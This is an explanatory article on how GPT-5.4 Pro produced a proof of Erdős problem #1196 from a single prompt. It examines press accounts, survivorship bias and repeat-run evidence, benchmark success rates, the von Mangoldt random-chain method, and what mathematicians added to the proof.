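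The first wave of coverage was about an amateur who beat the experts. The second wave focused on Lichtman waking up to find that someone had emailed him the answer.

More or Less could describe this scene because its reporters had spoken to both men, who gave them details that are not in the Scientific American article. Lichtman said that he was "immediately very skeptical" and that the output looked raw and unstructured, but that after he had read it for about an hour it was "pretty clear that it was correct". Price said he had given the answer to another copy of the model, which found no errors.

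Lichtman first came across the conjecture about the primes, now #164 on Bloom's list, as a final-year undergraduate, and solved it after four years. According to the presenter, he was also thinking about #1196 during those four years and continued for another three, which makes seven. His 2022 article deals with both problems, so it supports at least part of this account. But for more than half of the seven years, he was also working on #164, the problem he is best known for solving.

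The BBC had already weakened the qualification. The presenter speaks of a problem he "had been thinking about" for seven years, while the programme's web page, BBC World Service's *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), says he had been "working on" it for seven. The figure may predate the broadcast, since BestHub's undated article also mentions "seven years of work" and cites the Scientific American article and a post on X, not the BBC.

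BBC News Mundo's article, which newspapers in Guatemala and Argentina carried on 6 and 7 September, clearly derives from the radio script. Both describe mathematicians straining their brains for hundreds of years against fiendish problems, which they ponder, debate and publish papers about, and whose solution can be a life's work. Both then turn to 13 April and the AI. The main difference is that the Spanish version drops "appeared" from "appeared to solve", which made it more accurate because the proof had passed its check in Lean before the programme went out. The article also includes a photograph that Lichtman supplied, so it isn't purely a translation.

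BioBioChile's *La IA resolvió en 80 minutos un antiguo problema matemático* (2026) followed on 8 September. Its headline contrasts the AI's 80 minutes with an expert's seven years of failure. The date and the pairing of the two numbers suggest that the story came from BBC News Mundo's article, though both numbers were also in the May broadcast. The word "failure" is harsh, since the expert had held the record on the problem.

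Linternaute's French version credits the BBC for its quotations, gives the same example of a primitive set as the programme (4, 5 and 6), and has a headline close to a translation of BBC News Mundo's. It also mentions Erdős's half-empty suitcase, which isn't in the broadcast, so the writer probably worked from a written version, most likely the Spanish one. The story seems to have passed from the radio interviews to BBC News Mundo and then to Linternaute, so the three accounts count as one source for the seven years.

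Linternaute's text contradicts its headline, which describes seven years of "relentless research" on one riddle. The text says Lichtman spent four years on #164 and then three on #1196. The article also shifts some of the credit to Price by changing "clever prompt" to "clever question", which sounds like the problem itself, already decades older than Price, rather than a way of putting it to a machine.

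An automatic summary above the transcript of the BBC episode wrongly names the model as "GPT-4 Pro". In the transcript, Lichtman calls it GPT 5.4 Pro. The summary also repeats the presenter's "under 80 minutes", but the chat shows 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

Lichtman told More or Less that he was "instantly" very happy and had started work on related problems. He said a mathematician who cares about a question mostly wants to know the answer and wouldn't be upset if a colleague found it. The story of an amateur overtaking a professional implies that the professional minded, but Linternaute's writer kept Lichtman's reaction and described him as far from bitter.

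## Whether one question was enough

Scientific American's statement that Price got the proof "in response to a single prompt" is true of the conversation he shared. He sent one message, GPT-5.4 Pro worked on it for 80 minutes and 17 seconds, and the answer contained the proof. In a comment on Bloom's website, Price called it "a one-shot (supposed) solution", meaning that he had sent no follow-up. But one question to an AI model is not usually enough to settle an open problem. Price needed far more than that elsewhere, and tests that count the failures have found that most attempts on hard problems do not succeed.

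### The message and the 80 minutes

A reader copied Price's message into the Hacker News thread that pr337h4m started. Price first tells the model not to search the internet. He presents the task as a test of how well it can write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" about number theory and primitive sets, and asks for a full unconditional proof or disproof, meaning one that doesn't assume an unproved conjecture. He then states the problem and reminds the model that the argument may need novel elements.

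None of this is mathematical help. Price names the topic, primitive sets, but that is obvious from the problem. He asks for a proof or a disproof, so he doesn't tell the model whether the conjecture is true. Alexeev and colleagues call the chat "an autonomous run" of the model, which seems fair. They add that a similar run proved #1217, the question about chains of numbers.

The wording may still have mattered. Price did not tell the model that the problem was unsolved, a habit he and Barreto had formed with GPT-5.2. One Hacker News reader thought the ban on searching was the key, because a model that looked the problem up might treat it as impossible. Another replied that the model had learned from the internet anyway. A third wondered whether the call for unconventional ideas had helped. These are guesses, since nobody in the thread compared answers with and without the instructions.

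The model also tried several ideas in response to the single message. ChatGPT shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and Tao read the one for this chat. The model started on an approach close to the final proof, dropped it about halfway through, tried quite different directions, including a search for counterexamples, and then came back to it. Tao called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, though he thought many mathematicians' early work on a problem would look similar. By giving up on one attempt and starting another within a single answer, the model did much of what a user might otherwise do with follow-up messages.

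The choice of model mattered too. A reader who tried the same prompt on ChatGPT's free plan "ended up no where close". Another gave the problem to GPT-5.5 Pro and in 17 minutes had an answer with a claimed stronger bound of 1 + O(1/log x). A third used a Pro model with its longer thinking setting but got an immediate reply with no visible thinking. That reader wondered whether ChatGPT had silently switched models. Nobody in the thread reported checking these answers, so they are weak evidence about success rates, but they suggest that the same question can get very different responses depending on the plan and the day.

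### Price's other attempts

In the comment where he called #1196 a one-shot solution, Price contrasted it with #851. For that problem, he had the model continue from its previous answer more than 20 times, over perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. That is 11 to 15 times the length of the #1196 chat.

Price and Barreto normally had long exchanges with ChatGPT because they routinely had it check its own answers and try again. Castelvecchi reports that many mathematicians now check their own writing this way, and that the method is useful but unreliable, because models miss many errors and report others that don't exist. For #1196, Price asked another copy of the model to check the answer. It found nothing to fix, so he stopped after one round.

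The two had another success in March, with a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems. According to the research organisation's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Barreto and Price were the first to get a solution to one of these problems from GPT-5.4 Pro. Another user, Geby Jaff, got one shortly afterwards. In its own tests, Epoch AI found that three further models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, could also solve the problem at least some of the time. Price and Barreto were first because they were trying to solve a problem that was within reach of several systems.

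How often they tried and failed is unknown. Neither Scientific American nor Nature gives a count of Price's attempts, and none has turned up elsewhere. The public record consists of a few successes, the mistaken announcement about #333 and the remark about #851. There was some early evidence about other people's attempts. The headline of The Decoder's early 2026 article *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* added that a new database showed most attempts still failing.

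The shared link opens only one conversation, so it also can't rule out earlier, unsuccessful chats about #1196 itself. Price's comment implies that there were none, and later runs of the same model make that easy to believe.

### Ten more runs of the same problem

The idea for these runs came from Tao, in the comments on Bloom's website. He had tried and failed to find the point in the summary where the model came up with its central idea, and he could not see why it had kept that idea after abandoning so many others. He suggested that perhaps there was no strategy to find and people were simply "throwing things repeatedly at the wall and seeing what sticks".

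Survivorship bias is the false picture that results when people report successes and leave out failures. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of proving a conjecture and 1,000 people each ask it once, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a proof. If that person shares the chat and the others say nothing, the model appears to have solved the problem at the first attempt. Tao wrote that people were running thousands of instances on the Erdős problems, so something like this could have happened with #1196.

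He proposed running the model on #1196 several more times with internet access turned off. He asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment in advance and commit to reporting the results, good or bad.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, then sent Tao ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, with the model asked each time not to search the internet. Price had used the same model, so his proof could not have been in its training data. Tao read the runs quickly and counted eight claimed proofs and two responses that only rated the conjecture as plausible.

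Another commenter obtained the running times from Arb's Gavin Leech. The eight runs with proofs took between 37 minutes 36 seconds and 67 minutes 27 seconds, all quicker than Price's, and averaged just under 55 minutes. One of the failures lasted 65 minutes. The other stopped after 2 minutes 11 seconds, and Leech was unsure why but thought the run might have malfunctioned. The two failures also produced the longest answers, so a layperson could not have picked out the proofs by length.

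Almost all of the runs followed random chains of divisors, as Price's proof did, but none gave prominence to the particular chain in his proof, and two built theirs in a quite different way. Tao had earlier called the AI "lucky", in a sense, to have found the one approach that worked. Will Sawin, another mathematician working through the proof in the comments, replied that the approach worked for good reasons, but suspected that finding it had still taken some luck. After seeing the ten runs, Tao concluded that there were several natural ways to solve the problem, which made it quite tractable.

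The runs are therefore strong evidence against the charge that Price's success on #1196 was a fluke. If the model could prove the conjecture only one time in ten, a set of ten runs would contain eight or more proofs about once in 2.7 million sets. Ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 97 per cent. Even at the lower end, getting a proof at the first attempt would be unremarkable. The count of proofs rests mostly on Tao's quick reading, although Alexeev and colleagues later described several of the runs as proofs of the theorem and used them in the paper.

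Nothing in the comments shows that Arb announced the runs beforehand, as Tao had asked, though it may have done so elsewhere. Without an announcement, there is no way to know whether the public would have heard about ten failures. The reporting of the two failed runs is some reassurance. So is the high success rate, because someone would have had to discard a great many runs to get eight proofs in ten from a model that rarely succeeded.

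The bigger limitation is the choice of problem. Arb ran #1196 because the model had already solved it, and a model is more likely to solve a problem it has solved once than most others. The ten runs therefore don't show how well it would do on the other problems on the list. If Price was lucky, it was in picking #1196 that Monday. Anyone with the same subscription who had entered that problem would probably have got a proof within a try or two.

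### Counting the failures

Estimating how often a question to an AI model succeeds requires fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting every result. Public evidence seldom met that standard in 2026. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that successes "are announced and failures are not", and that people often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. In August, for example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

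In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, which Epoch AI published on 1 September, supplies the denominator. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, without human guidance and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To score, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

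A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. At $300 per attempt, a 3 per cent success rate works out to about $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. They report these separately from the score because the conditions varied. Counting every attempt, including those in the benchmark, the model solved five of the 68:

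| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and solved none of them. The whole exercise cost more than $220,000.

These figures put Arb's result in context. A model solves some problems on nearly every attempt and most problems on none, and a second or third attempt makes a difference for only a few. For GPT-5.4 Pro, #1196 was evidently one of the easy ones, as #74 and #126 were for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who asks one question about each of many problems will eventually reach an easy one, and to others it will look as though one question was enough.

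The benchmark's problems are much harder than a random draw from the list would have been, so the 3 per cent is not an estimate of Price's chances in April. Bloom picked the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five problems of the benchmark's calibre by August.

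The date biased the selection further against the models. People had been giving Erdős problems to AI models in large numbers since late 2025, and any problem that a model could solve in one chat was likely to come off the open list. #1196 itself was off the list by the end of April. The problems still open in August were those that had withstood all these attempts.

The Lean requirement is a further handicap, since a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI cites Erdős problem #90, on distances between points in the plane. The proof from OpenAI's model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Price's model only had to write its proof in words, and other people then had it translated.

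The models in the benchmark had the advantage of being newer than Price's, but GPT-5.5, the direct successor to the one he used, still solved nothing.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a study that comes closer to a random draw. Earlier in 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean, without selecting for difficulty. It settled nine statements, again about 3 per cent. The nine came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously solved. The system also had to write its proofs in Lean, so the figure may understate how often a model would succeed if it could answer in words.

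On other kinds of problem, success was much more common. Tao's essay cites First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research questions whose answers they have found but not published. In its second batch, four AI systems tried ten questions, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of them. The contributors knew that a short proof existed in every case, which nobody can guarantee for an open Erdős problem.

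The benchmark's published scores date from September, and more of its problems have been solved since. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. That is a quarter of the list, but it isn't any model's success rate, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts.

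Many of the 17 came from a single release. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a broad set of results from an internal model that the public could not use. This time, the number of problems attempted was also reported. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. Leech also supplied the running times for the ten runs on #1196.

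OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). So by October, one question was often enough for the problems the model could solve, but more than nine in ten of the problems it tried yielded nothing. Price had shared his question on the day he asked it, whereas OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot see the rest.

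## Whether the AI's method was new

Mathematicians had known every tool in GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for decades, but there is no record of anyone using them together on primitive sets. Scientific American printed the phrase "a method no human had thought of" under its headline. That is about right for the method as a whole, but wrong if it means that the AI invented the tools. The argument takes less than a page, according to Physics World, and a non-specialist can follow it in outline.

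### Why a random chain helps

Repeatedly dividing a whole number by one of its divisors greater than 1 produces a chain that ends at 1, such as 12, 6, 2, 1. Each number in the chain divides all the numbers before it. No member of a primitive set divides another, so the chain can contain at most one member of any primitive set.

If the chain is chosen at random, each number n has some probability of being in it. Two members of a primitive set can never both be in the chain, just as one roll of a die can't give both a 3 and a 5. The probabilities of events that exclude each other add up to at most 1, so the probabilities of a primitive set's members do too.

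Each number n in a primitive set contributes 1/(n log n) to the set's Erdős sum. If a random chain contains every integer n with a probability close to 1/(n log n), then the Erdős sum of a primitive set is at most about 1, as #1196 conjectures for sets of large numbers. Finding one such random chain is therefore enough to bound the sum for every primitive set.

Alexeev and colleagues point out that such a chain had to exist if the conjecture was true. This follows from a standard principle of linear programming and Richard Stanley's 1986 theorem about ordered collections. But the theorem doesn't show how to construct the chain, and finding a good one was the hard part.

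### The von Mangoldt chain from 12

The AI's chain uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool for studying the primes. Λ(n) is log p if n is a prime p or one of its powers (p², p³ and so on), and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, Λ(3) equals log 3, and Λ(6) is 0.

The sum of Λ(q) over all the divisors q of a number n is always log n. This is because n has only one factorisation into primes, and each prime contributes its logarithm once for each time it appears. For 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12.

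Dividing each Λ(q) by log n therefore gives a set of probabilities. At each step, the von Mangoldt chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12 there are three possible moves:

- divide by 2 and go to 6, with probability log 2/log 12, or about 0.28
- divide by 4 and go to 3, also with probability log 2/log 12, or about 0.28
- divide by 3 and go to 4, with probability log 3/log 12, or about 0.44

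These add up to 1, as probabilities must. The same rule then applies to the next number. From 6, the chain goes to 3 with probability 0.39 or to 2 with probability 0.61. From 4, it goes to 2 or straight to 1, with equal probability. From 2 or 3, it can only go to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives every chain that starts at 12:

| Chain | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.279 |
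| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0.171 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0.108 |

The set {3, 4} is primitive, and no chain in the table contains both numbers. The chain passes through 3 with probability 0.387 and through 4 with probability 0.442, so it passes through one of them with probability 0.829. The remaining 0.171 is the probability of the chain 12, 6, 2, 1, which avoids both.

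### Why this chain suits the Erdős sum

The full proof gives a weight to each of many starting points between x (the lower limit for the set's members) and some far larger number. The weights are like traffic that flows from larger numbers down to smaller ones. The aim is to make the traffic through each n equal to 1/(n log n).

Traffic reaches n from its multiples. If the multiple nq already carries the right amount, 1/(nq log(nq)), it sends the fraction Λ(q)/log(nq) of this to n. The total arriving at n is then the sum, over all q, of

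Λ(q) / (nq × (log(nq))²).

The function Λ is 0 at most numbers and fairly large at the primes, but its average is about 1. Replacing it by 1 turns the total into a sum that can be estimated with first-year calculus, and the result is about 1/(n log n), the amount required. The incoming total never exceeds this amount, and where it falls short, the proof makes up the difference by starting new chains at n.

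Every chain drops below x exactly once on its way to 1, so the total weight of the chains equals the weight that crosses x. Each number n below x receives a weight of about 1/(n log x) from above x. The sum of 1/n over all the numbers below x is about log x, so the total weight is about 1. No chain meets a primitive set twice, so the weight passing through the set, which is its Erdős sum, can't exceed this total. The approximations account for the small excess over 1 in the theorem.

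Will Sawin gave a reason for this good fit in the comments on Bloom's website. The share of traffic that passes from nq to n depends on how q factorises, but only on the size of n. The weight 1/(n log n) also depends only on the size of n, so it can reproduce itself from one step to the next.

Removing a single prime at each step seems a more natural rule, but it is harder to use. Barreto found a neat formula for its weights, but they were too small for numbers with repeated prime factors. This was why Tao had called the AI "lucky" in its choice. Sawin thought better weights probably existed for the single-prime rule too, though perhaps without a neat formula, and Tao agreed.

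### The older approach

Earlier proofs also relied on a chain, although it wasn't described as one. In effect, they always removed the largest prime factor. Starting from 12, this means removing 3, then 2, then 2 again, which always gives 12, 4, 2, 1. The von Mangoldt chain favours large prime factors but sometimes removes a small one first. From 2,018, which is 2 × 1,009, it removes 1,009 with probability 0.91 and 2 with probability 0.09.

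In the earlier work, this rule is stated in terms of multiples. It assigns each member of a primitive set the multiples whose extra prime factors are at least as large as the member's own largest prime factor. For 2, these are all the even numbers, or half of the whole numbers, and for 3, they are the odd multiples of 3, or one number in six. Lichtman compares the system to the way a dictionary indexes words, with primes in place of letters, according to Quanta Magazine (2022). The groups of multiples for different members never overlap, so their shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1.

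The loss comes from converting these shares into Erdős sums, which requires a theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Franz Mertens. For a number n whose largest prime factor is P, the share is about 0.56/(n log P). P can be as large as n, so the share is guaranteed only to be at least about 0.56/(n log n). Dividing 1 by 0.56 gives an upper limit of about 1.78 for the Erdős sum, well above the 1 that #1196 requires.

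No refinement of that argument could have closed the gap. As Alexeev and colleagues note, Lichtman had found sets of large numbers that meet every condition the argument uses and have scores of about 1.78. These sets aren't primitive, but an argument based only on largest prime factors can't distinguish them from primitive sets.

Lichtman got down to 1.399 by studying the second-largest prime factor as well. In a comment on Bloom's website, he wrote that he had long wanted to extend this to the third-largest, the fourth-largest and so on. Each further prime added a dimension to an optimisation problem that already looked complicated. He had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small numbers of primes. The AI's proof uses all the prime factors at once, and the optimisation problem never arises. Lichtman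 found it satisfying to see this "Gordian knot" cut.

### What the wrong turn was

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He said they had all begun with the same standard moves, as if there were "some kind of mental block". A discussion on Bloom's website established what the wrong turn had been.

Tao first suggested that earlier authors had moved the problem to a continuous setting, replacing sums over whole numbers with integrals, while the AI had stayed with whole numbers. Another commenter couldn't see where the literature did this. Erdős's 1935 argument sorts whole numbers into separate groups, and Lichtman's work builds on it. The one paper that did use integrals got a sharper estimate for its particular sets than the new method gives. The commenter wrote that the old approach was, if anything,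 *too* discrete, because it put each number wholly into one group when it should have spread the number's weight over several possibilities.

Tao then restated the contrast as "Archimedean" versus "arithmetic". The older arguments used a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one requires all of its prime factors. Lichtman replied that this was exactly his own view in different words. The commenter seems to have been right about the history, and Tao's second version fits the mathematics better than his first.

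Press accounts also conflict on where human mathematicians went wrong. Physics World reports that they started from a framing by Erdős based on probability theory, and that the AI took another route. Castelvecchi writes that people had rephrased the problem in terms of probability, while GPT kept to its original language. But The Decoder reports Barreto's view that the creative step was using Markov chains, random processes in which each move depends only on the current position. On that view, the AI contributed the use of probability, which the other two accounts treat as the humans' wrong turn.

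Tao's blog post partly reconciles these accounts. He writes that the AI-assisted proofs contained the key idea, but not quite in the notation and framework of the paper. One can do the whole calculation with sums and the von Mangoldt function, without mentioning probability, and recognise a random process in it afterwards. Physics World is wrong about the framing, however, because Erdős and his colleagues stated the conjecture as a bound on a sum.

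### Old parts in a new place

The idea of catching a set with a random chain dates back to at least 1966, when David Lubell used it in a short proof of Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem. The theorem limits how many sets a family can have if none of them contains another.

It has an equivalent in terms of divisors. The number 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and has 16 divisors. A chain starts at 210 and loses one of its remaining primes at random at each step until it reaches 1. It must pass through one of the six products of two primes (6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35), and it has a 1/6 chance of passing through each. It is more likely to pass through any of the other divisors. The probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1, so no primitive set of divisors of 210 can have more than six members.

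Alexeev and colleagues say their arguments can be seen as generalisations of Lubell's. They replace a finite collection of divisors with all the whole numbers, and equal chances with von Mangoldt weights. The sum rule for those weights is basic textbook material. Lubell's argument is well known in combinatorics, where problems about families like Sperner's are common.

They write that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since 1935. Some caution is reasonable, because Price and Barreto had already announced one "new" solution that turned out to be in a paper by Erdős. The evidence that the method is new is much stronger this time. Lichtman had spent years on the problem and knew the literature as well as anyone. By 1 June, more than six weeks after the proof became public, Bloom's page still credited the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, and nobody in the long discussion below it had produced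 an earlier source. Nobody seems to have published the method before, though this can't rule out that someone had thought of it.

The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts AI's recent mathematical results into two groups, counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and novel applications of known techniques that experts "either did not know or did not think of using". The proof of #1196 fits the second group closely, because the experts knew the von Mangoldt function very well but hadn't thought to use it here.

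### Where the idea came from

The finished proof depends on the von Mangoldt function, but the function never appears in the visible summary of the model's reasoning, so the summary doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model dropped one approach and later resumed it, and Tao, in the comments on Bloom's website, identified that approach as similar to Lubell's. By the time the model resumed it, the weights were closer to those of the older, largest-prime method.

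A commenter tried to reconstruct the missing step with a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Weights on the divisors of n become probabilities when divided by their total. According to the model's output, log n was strongly preferable as that total, because otherwise there was no reason to expect the sums to simplify. The von Mangoldt function is the only one whose values over the divisors of n add up to log n for every n, so choosing log n determines the weights. This would make the discovery a short step for anyone already looking for a random chain. But the commenter called the reasons "rather ad hoc", and nobody knows whether the model in Price's chat followed them.

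Another reader continued Price's conversation and asked the model to account for its solution. The model didn't identify the moment of discovery either, but it wrote that it had kept this approach and dropped others because "its defects were more repairable". Tao found the resulting log somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the most important points. When a model is asked about its earlier reasoning, it generates new text, which may be a plausible story rather than a record of that reasoning.

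Tao tentatively suggested that these models are still weak at developing a strategy. As evidence, he said that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine steps and give little emphasis to the most original ones. If he is right, the model may have produced a new idea without marking it as important. The summary at least makes pure chance a less likely explanation, because a version of Lubell's idea appears in it from early on.

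### What else the method settled

A method can be new and still be good for only one problem. This one quickly proved useful elsewhere. Alexeev and colleagues apply it to five other questions:

| Question | Before April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| #1217: does every sufficiently dense set contain a long, endless chain of numbers, each dividing the next? | Open | Yes |
| Does {2} have the highest score of any primitive set of even numbers? | Open | Yes |
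| For odd numbers with at least k prime factors, does the set of those with exactly k score highest? | Open | Yes |
| #164: do the primes score highest of all primitive sets? | Proved by Lichtman in 2022 | Shorter proof |
| How large can the sum of 1/n be for the part of a primitive set that lies in a given range? | Upper limit proved in 2004 | Short new proof |

The question about odd numbers is a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, which is false if one allows even numbers. Specialists had long seen it as a "master theorem" for the subject.

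The proof of #1217 runs the chain in the opposite direction, upwards from 1 without end, and the chain passes through each n with probability about 1/(n log n). If a set's Erdős sum keeps growing at a certain rate, so does the average number of its members that a random chain meets, and some chain must meet at least that many. Finding a single endless chain whose count is high again and again as the numbers grow requires a further estimate.

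The theorem about #1196 doesn't seem to settle #1217 by itself. Alexeev and colleagues note that it gives long finite chains, with no obvious way to join them into an infinite one.

Others have also taken up the method. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar techniques to answer another Erdős question, #858, about sets that avoid only certain kinds of divisibility. Sawin found versions of the results for polynomials, and Ofir Gorodetsky for permutations. In his blog post, Tao proposes research towards a wider theory, a "developmental anatomy of integers", in which a large number is the outcome of a process that adds or removes primes over time.

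The method also has weaknesses. The von Mangoldt chain can jump over a primitive set. For example, the chain 12, 3, 1 skips every number with exactly two prime factors. Alexeev and colleagues had to adjust the rule in several proofs to prevent such jumps. They doubt that the original chain is the best tool for reducing the remaining error in #1196. They also found it hard to apply to #143, an Erdős problem about sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because those numbers have no obvious equivalent of the divisibility chains.

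### How mathematicians rated it

Castelvecchi reports that Lichtman, writing on X, compared the proof to AI finding a new chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". The comparison suits the case well, since a new opening uses the same pieces and rules as the old ones.

The "Book proof" praise that Physics World quotes is also Lichtman's, not Tao's. Bloom's response to the proof, according to Lichtman, was more tentative: "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?" Lichtman must have meant the argument, not the writing, because he told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor".

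Few people are better qualified than Lichtman to judge a proof about primitive sets, but he is not neutral. He became an author of the paper, and critics have pointed out that he is involved with Math, Inc., the start-up whose software produced the Lean version. Barreto, who called the key step creative, was about to join OpenAI. Tao had less at stake when he wrote, in a comment quoted by The Decoder, that the link with Markov processes would be a "meaningful contribution" going well beyond this problem.

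The most useful outside opinion comes from Daniel Litt at the University of Toronto, who had no part in the paper and is critical of the hype about AI and mathematics. He told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems from the preceding months. His praise is modest, but he agrees with Lichtman and Tao that #1196 was a step up from those earlier solutions.

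By August, mathematicians had bigger results to compare it with. Quanta Magazine described #1196 as one of Price and Barreto's "more significant results", but said the first historically significant AI proof was OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, announced on 20 May. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. In a commentary published with the counterexample, Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that," he added. The proof of #1196 had already been public for a month, so his comparison includes it.

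The solution of #1196 and the unit distance counterexample are new in a similar way, because both apply known tools from one part of mathematics to a problem in another. They differ in the importance of the problem and the difficulty of the construction. The unit distance conjecture was one of Erdős's best-known problems, and mathematicians had generally believed it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called the counterexample "intimidating", whereas Tao described the chains behind #1196 as very natural in retrospect.

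OpenAI announced ten more results in August, which led Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, to look for a pattern. He called the ten "extraordinarily impressive", but didn't think language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would let them produce far more results. He also noticed that, for almost all of the most famous problems they had solved, the models had found counterexamples rather than proofs. For problem #1196, which is less famous, the model proved the conjecture.

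## What mathematicians added to the AI's proof

A common correction to the story of the amateur and the chatbot, that human experts had to refine the AI's work, is true of the writing. Experts also recognised that the proof mattered, checked it and took its idea much further. But Alexeev and colleagues credit GPT-5.4 Pro with the initial proof, and none of the mathematicians who have described it say that the model left it unfinished.

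### What was poor about the raw output

The correction goes back to a remark by Lichtman in Scientific American: "The raw output of ChatGPT's proof was actually quite poor." He said an expert had to "sift through" it and understand what it "was trying to say". Lichtman was complaining that the text was hard to follow, and did not say that steps were missing or wrong. One reader in the thread that pr337h4m started replied that they felt this way about every mathematics paper.

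Tao's complaint that the proof dwelt on routine steps was also about presentation. In the same comment on Bloom's website, he said the AI had somehow managed to "convert the viable idea into an actual proof". Lichtman was convinced after an hour's reading, which would have been very little time to repair a serious gap.

The bound on the error also came from the model. In April, heise online reported that the model's proof already gave the rate, 1/log x.

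The raw output was probably not very long. In the ten repeat runs that Arb Research shared with Tao, the eight answers with proofs were between 4,060 and 5,919 bytes, roughly two pages. Price's answer came from the same model and may have been similar. According to The Decoder, the model then took another 30 minutes to turn its solution into a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. Lichtman's "raw output" could mean either the answer in the chat or this paper.

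Experts often fill in small steps in their heads as they read, and Lichtman may have done so here. But if the proof had lacked an important idea, someone would have had to supply it, and the later paper would have been the natural place to say so.

### From the chat to a readable proof

Price's contribution was to choose the problem, write the message and make the answer public, though he couldn't judge it himself.

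Barreto saw that this answer was worth an expert's time. That mattered because mathematicians now receive far more AI-written proofs than they can read. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people post papers of 100 to 200 pages for which AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and that "no human has read" them. At first glance, a correct proof by an amateur using a chatbot looks much like these papers.

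Lichtman and Tao then shortened the argument to bring out its main idea. An eight-page note that set the argument out in order also existed by the time *A formula from another field opened Erdős problem* appeared on the programmers' site dev.to.

Meanwhile, people on Bloom's website were looking for better versions. The model's proof sends weight down from larger numbers to smaller ones, and the weight 1/(n log n) reproduces itself only approximately at each step. Tao conjectured that some nearby weight would reproduce itself exactly. George Lowther proved that one exists, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula for it:

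ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ log n / (ζ(s) nˢ) ds,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, the sum of 1/nˢ over all whole numbers n from 1 upwards. Scored with ν, a primitive set can never total more than exactly 1. The small error in the theorem comes only from converting ν back to 1/(n log n).

Several of Arb's runs produced the same sharper result, so this is not clearly a case of people improving on the machine. Arb had told the model not to search the internet, so it probably did not copy the formula from the website.

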